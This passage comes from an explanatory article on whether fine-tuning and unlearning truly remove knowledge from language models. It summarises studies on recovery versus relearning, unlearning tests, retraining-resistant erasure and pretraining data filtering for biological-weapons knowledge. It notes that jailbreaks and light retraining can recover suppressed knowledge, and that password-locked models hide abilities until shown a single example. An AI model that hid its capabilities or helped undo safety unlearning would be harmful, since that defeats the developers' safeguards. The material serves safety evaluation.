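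The model apparently learned to do this, since it failed on strings where the pattern did not hold. When Jain and colleagues removed between 5 and 15 neurons, the units that compute individual activations, the model could count a's again but lost its skill at the new task. A linear probe could also still read the number of a's from the activations. They call the added part a "wrapper" around the old ability.

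The result depends on how strong the fine-tuning is. It came from fine-tuning with a learning rate a hundredth of the one used in pretraining. In a related set of models, a higher rate changed the computation learned in pretraining, provided that the data offered no shortcut. The result also comes from models far too simple to show how a chatbot works, though researchers have traced refusal in some much larger models to small parts that they could separate from the rest.

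### Recovery and relearning

Retraining can make a model give an answer through either recovery or relearning. In recovery, the information was still in the parameters, and retraining makes the model use it. In relearning, the information was gone or had never been there, and retraining supplies it. Suppose the company with the cooking model trains it to forget every capital, and researchers then retrain it on a list of capitals. If the list includes Canberra, a correct answer about Australia could come from either process. If the list leaves out Australia and the model still answers "Canberra", that suggests recovery, unless the model could have guessed.

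The best control is a model that never had the information and gets the same retraining. Jain and colleagues took small language models that write children's stories, fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Their control model had never seen a story with a twist. The table gives the share of stories that a classifier judged to contain a twist.

| Retraining steps | Fine-tuned to avoid twists | Never saw twists |
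|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models start at the same level, but the one that used to write twists returns to them much faster than the control learns to write them. This early lead is the evidence of recovery. After 3,000 steps the control has caught up, so a researcher who tested only then, or who had no control, could not have distinguished recovery from new learning. The figures are noisy, and one of the other fine-tuned versions fell from 88% to 50% between 30 and 300 steps.

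### Testing whether unlearning removes anything

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Developers also use the word for methods that alter the prompt, the activations or the reasoning while the model runs, without changing its parameters. *K-Bench* (2026) notes that these methods may suppress what a model outputs without changing what it represents. It is harder to determine whether methods that do change the parameters remove the knowledge.

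Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, begin with a strict definition of removal. If unlearning had removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the model's parameters would differ only by random variation from those of a model that had learned 1949 instead and then gone through the same unlearning.

Nobody can check this directly, so they test it by retraining. They take a set of facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and have a model unlearn them all. They then retrain it on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Since the retraining does not contain the answers to the test, any that return must have been in the parameters. The recovery rate is

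accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

The study tested three unlearning methods, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One trained the model to give the facts a lower probability, one disrupted its activations on the subject, and one taught it wrong answers. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

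The test used multiple-choice questions, so some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80% with four options per question, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the retrained model scored about 70%. After allowing for guesses, the original would know 73% of the answers and the retrained model 61%, or more than four fifths as many.

A fourth set of facts consisted of the birth years of invented people, which the researchers had to add by fine-tuning. As a control, they took a model that had never learned these birth years and retrained it on four fifths of them. It scored at most 31.2% on the rest, so retraining alone taught it almost nothing about them.

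Two of the three unlearning methods had a recovery rate below 35% on the birthdays. The original model can't score more than 100%, so the unlearned models must have scored below 35%, little better than the control. Facts that a model learns in fine-tuning therefore seem easier to remove than facts from pretraining, although this rests on one set of invented facts. A developer who tests an unlearning method on planted facts may thus greatly overestimate how well it works.

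Knowledge may remain in a model even if retraining fails to recover it. If a model hid each fact in a different part of its parameters, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. Deeb and Roger tried to create such a case by making a model hide some people's birthdays but not others'. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays was 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, but they caution that hiding that arises naturally may be different. Probes are even less reliable than retraining, because they do poorly on models treated with the method that disrupts activations, even though jailbreaks can still extract the knowledge.

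Newer unlearning methods are designed to survive retraining. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, argue that ordinary unlearning leaves the knowledge in place and suppresses the unwanted answer using parameters that had played no part in producing it, so a little more training undoes the suppression. Their method limits how much those parameters can change, so that the training has to weaken the ones that were producing the answer. A second restriction protects parameters that matter for other subjects.

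They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. After plain gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the unwanted text less likely, it scored 37.6%, and retraining raised this to 52.4%. After the new method, retraining raised the score only from 31.9% to 32.5%. An earlier method, CIR, did almost as well, with 32.4% before retraining and 33.4% after, so it had already achieved most of the improvement over gradient ascent.

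The retraining in this test was fairly light. It used a fifth of the forgotten material, passed over it three times, and trained small added components instead of the whole model. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates and kept the best result. When they tested an earlier method designed to resist retraining, they needed a wider search to recover the knowledge. The scores reported by Li and colleagues are encouraging, but more thorough retraining might still recover the knowledge.

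### Models that never saw the material

Developers can avoid having to remove knowledge from a model by keeping the material out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. They filtered the pretraining text by first using a list of terms to flag suspect documents, then using a trained classifier to examine those more closely. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text.

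The filtered models did poorly on questions about the filtered subject and showed no loss on unrelated abilities. They resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of later training on text about the subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Training on that scale supplies the missing material, so the models learn the subject from it. The password-locked models already had the ability and sometimes needed only one example to show it.

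This contrast is good evidence that such knowledge comes from pretraining and that most fine-tuning does not remove it. The filter's effect on much larger models is less certain. Larger models store rarer facts, so the few documents that a filter misses could have a greater effect on them, and they might also infer some of the missing facts from those the filter lets through.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when the prompt contained it, as it might if a model could search the web. They had kept the general ability to read and apply such facts.
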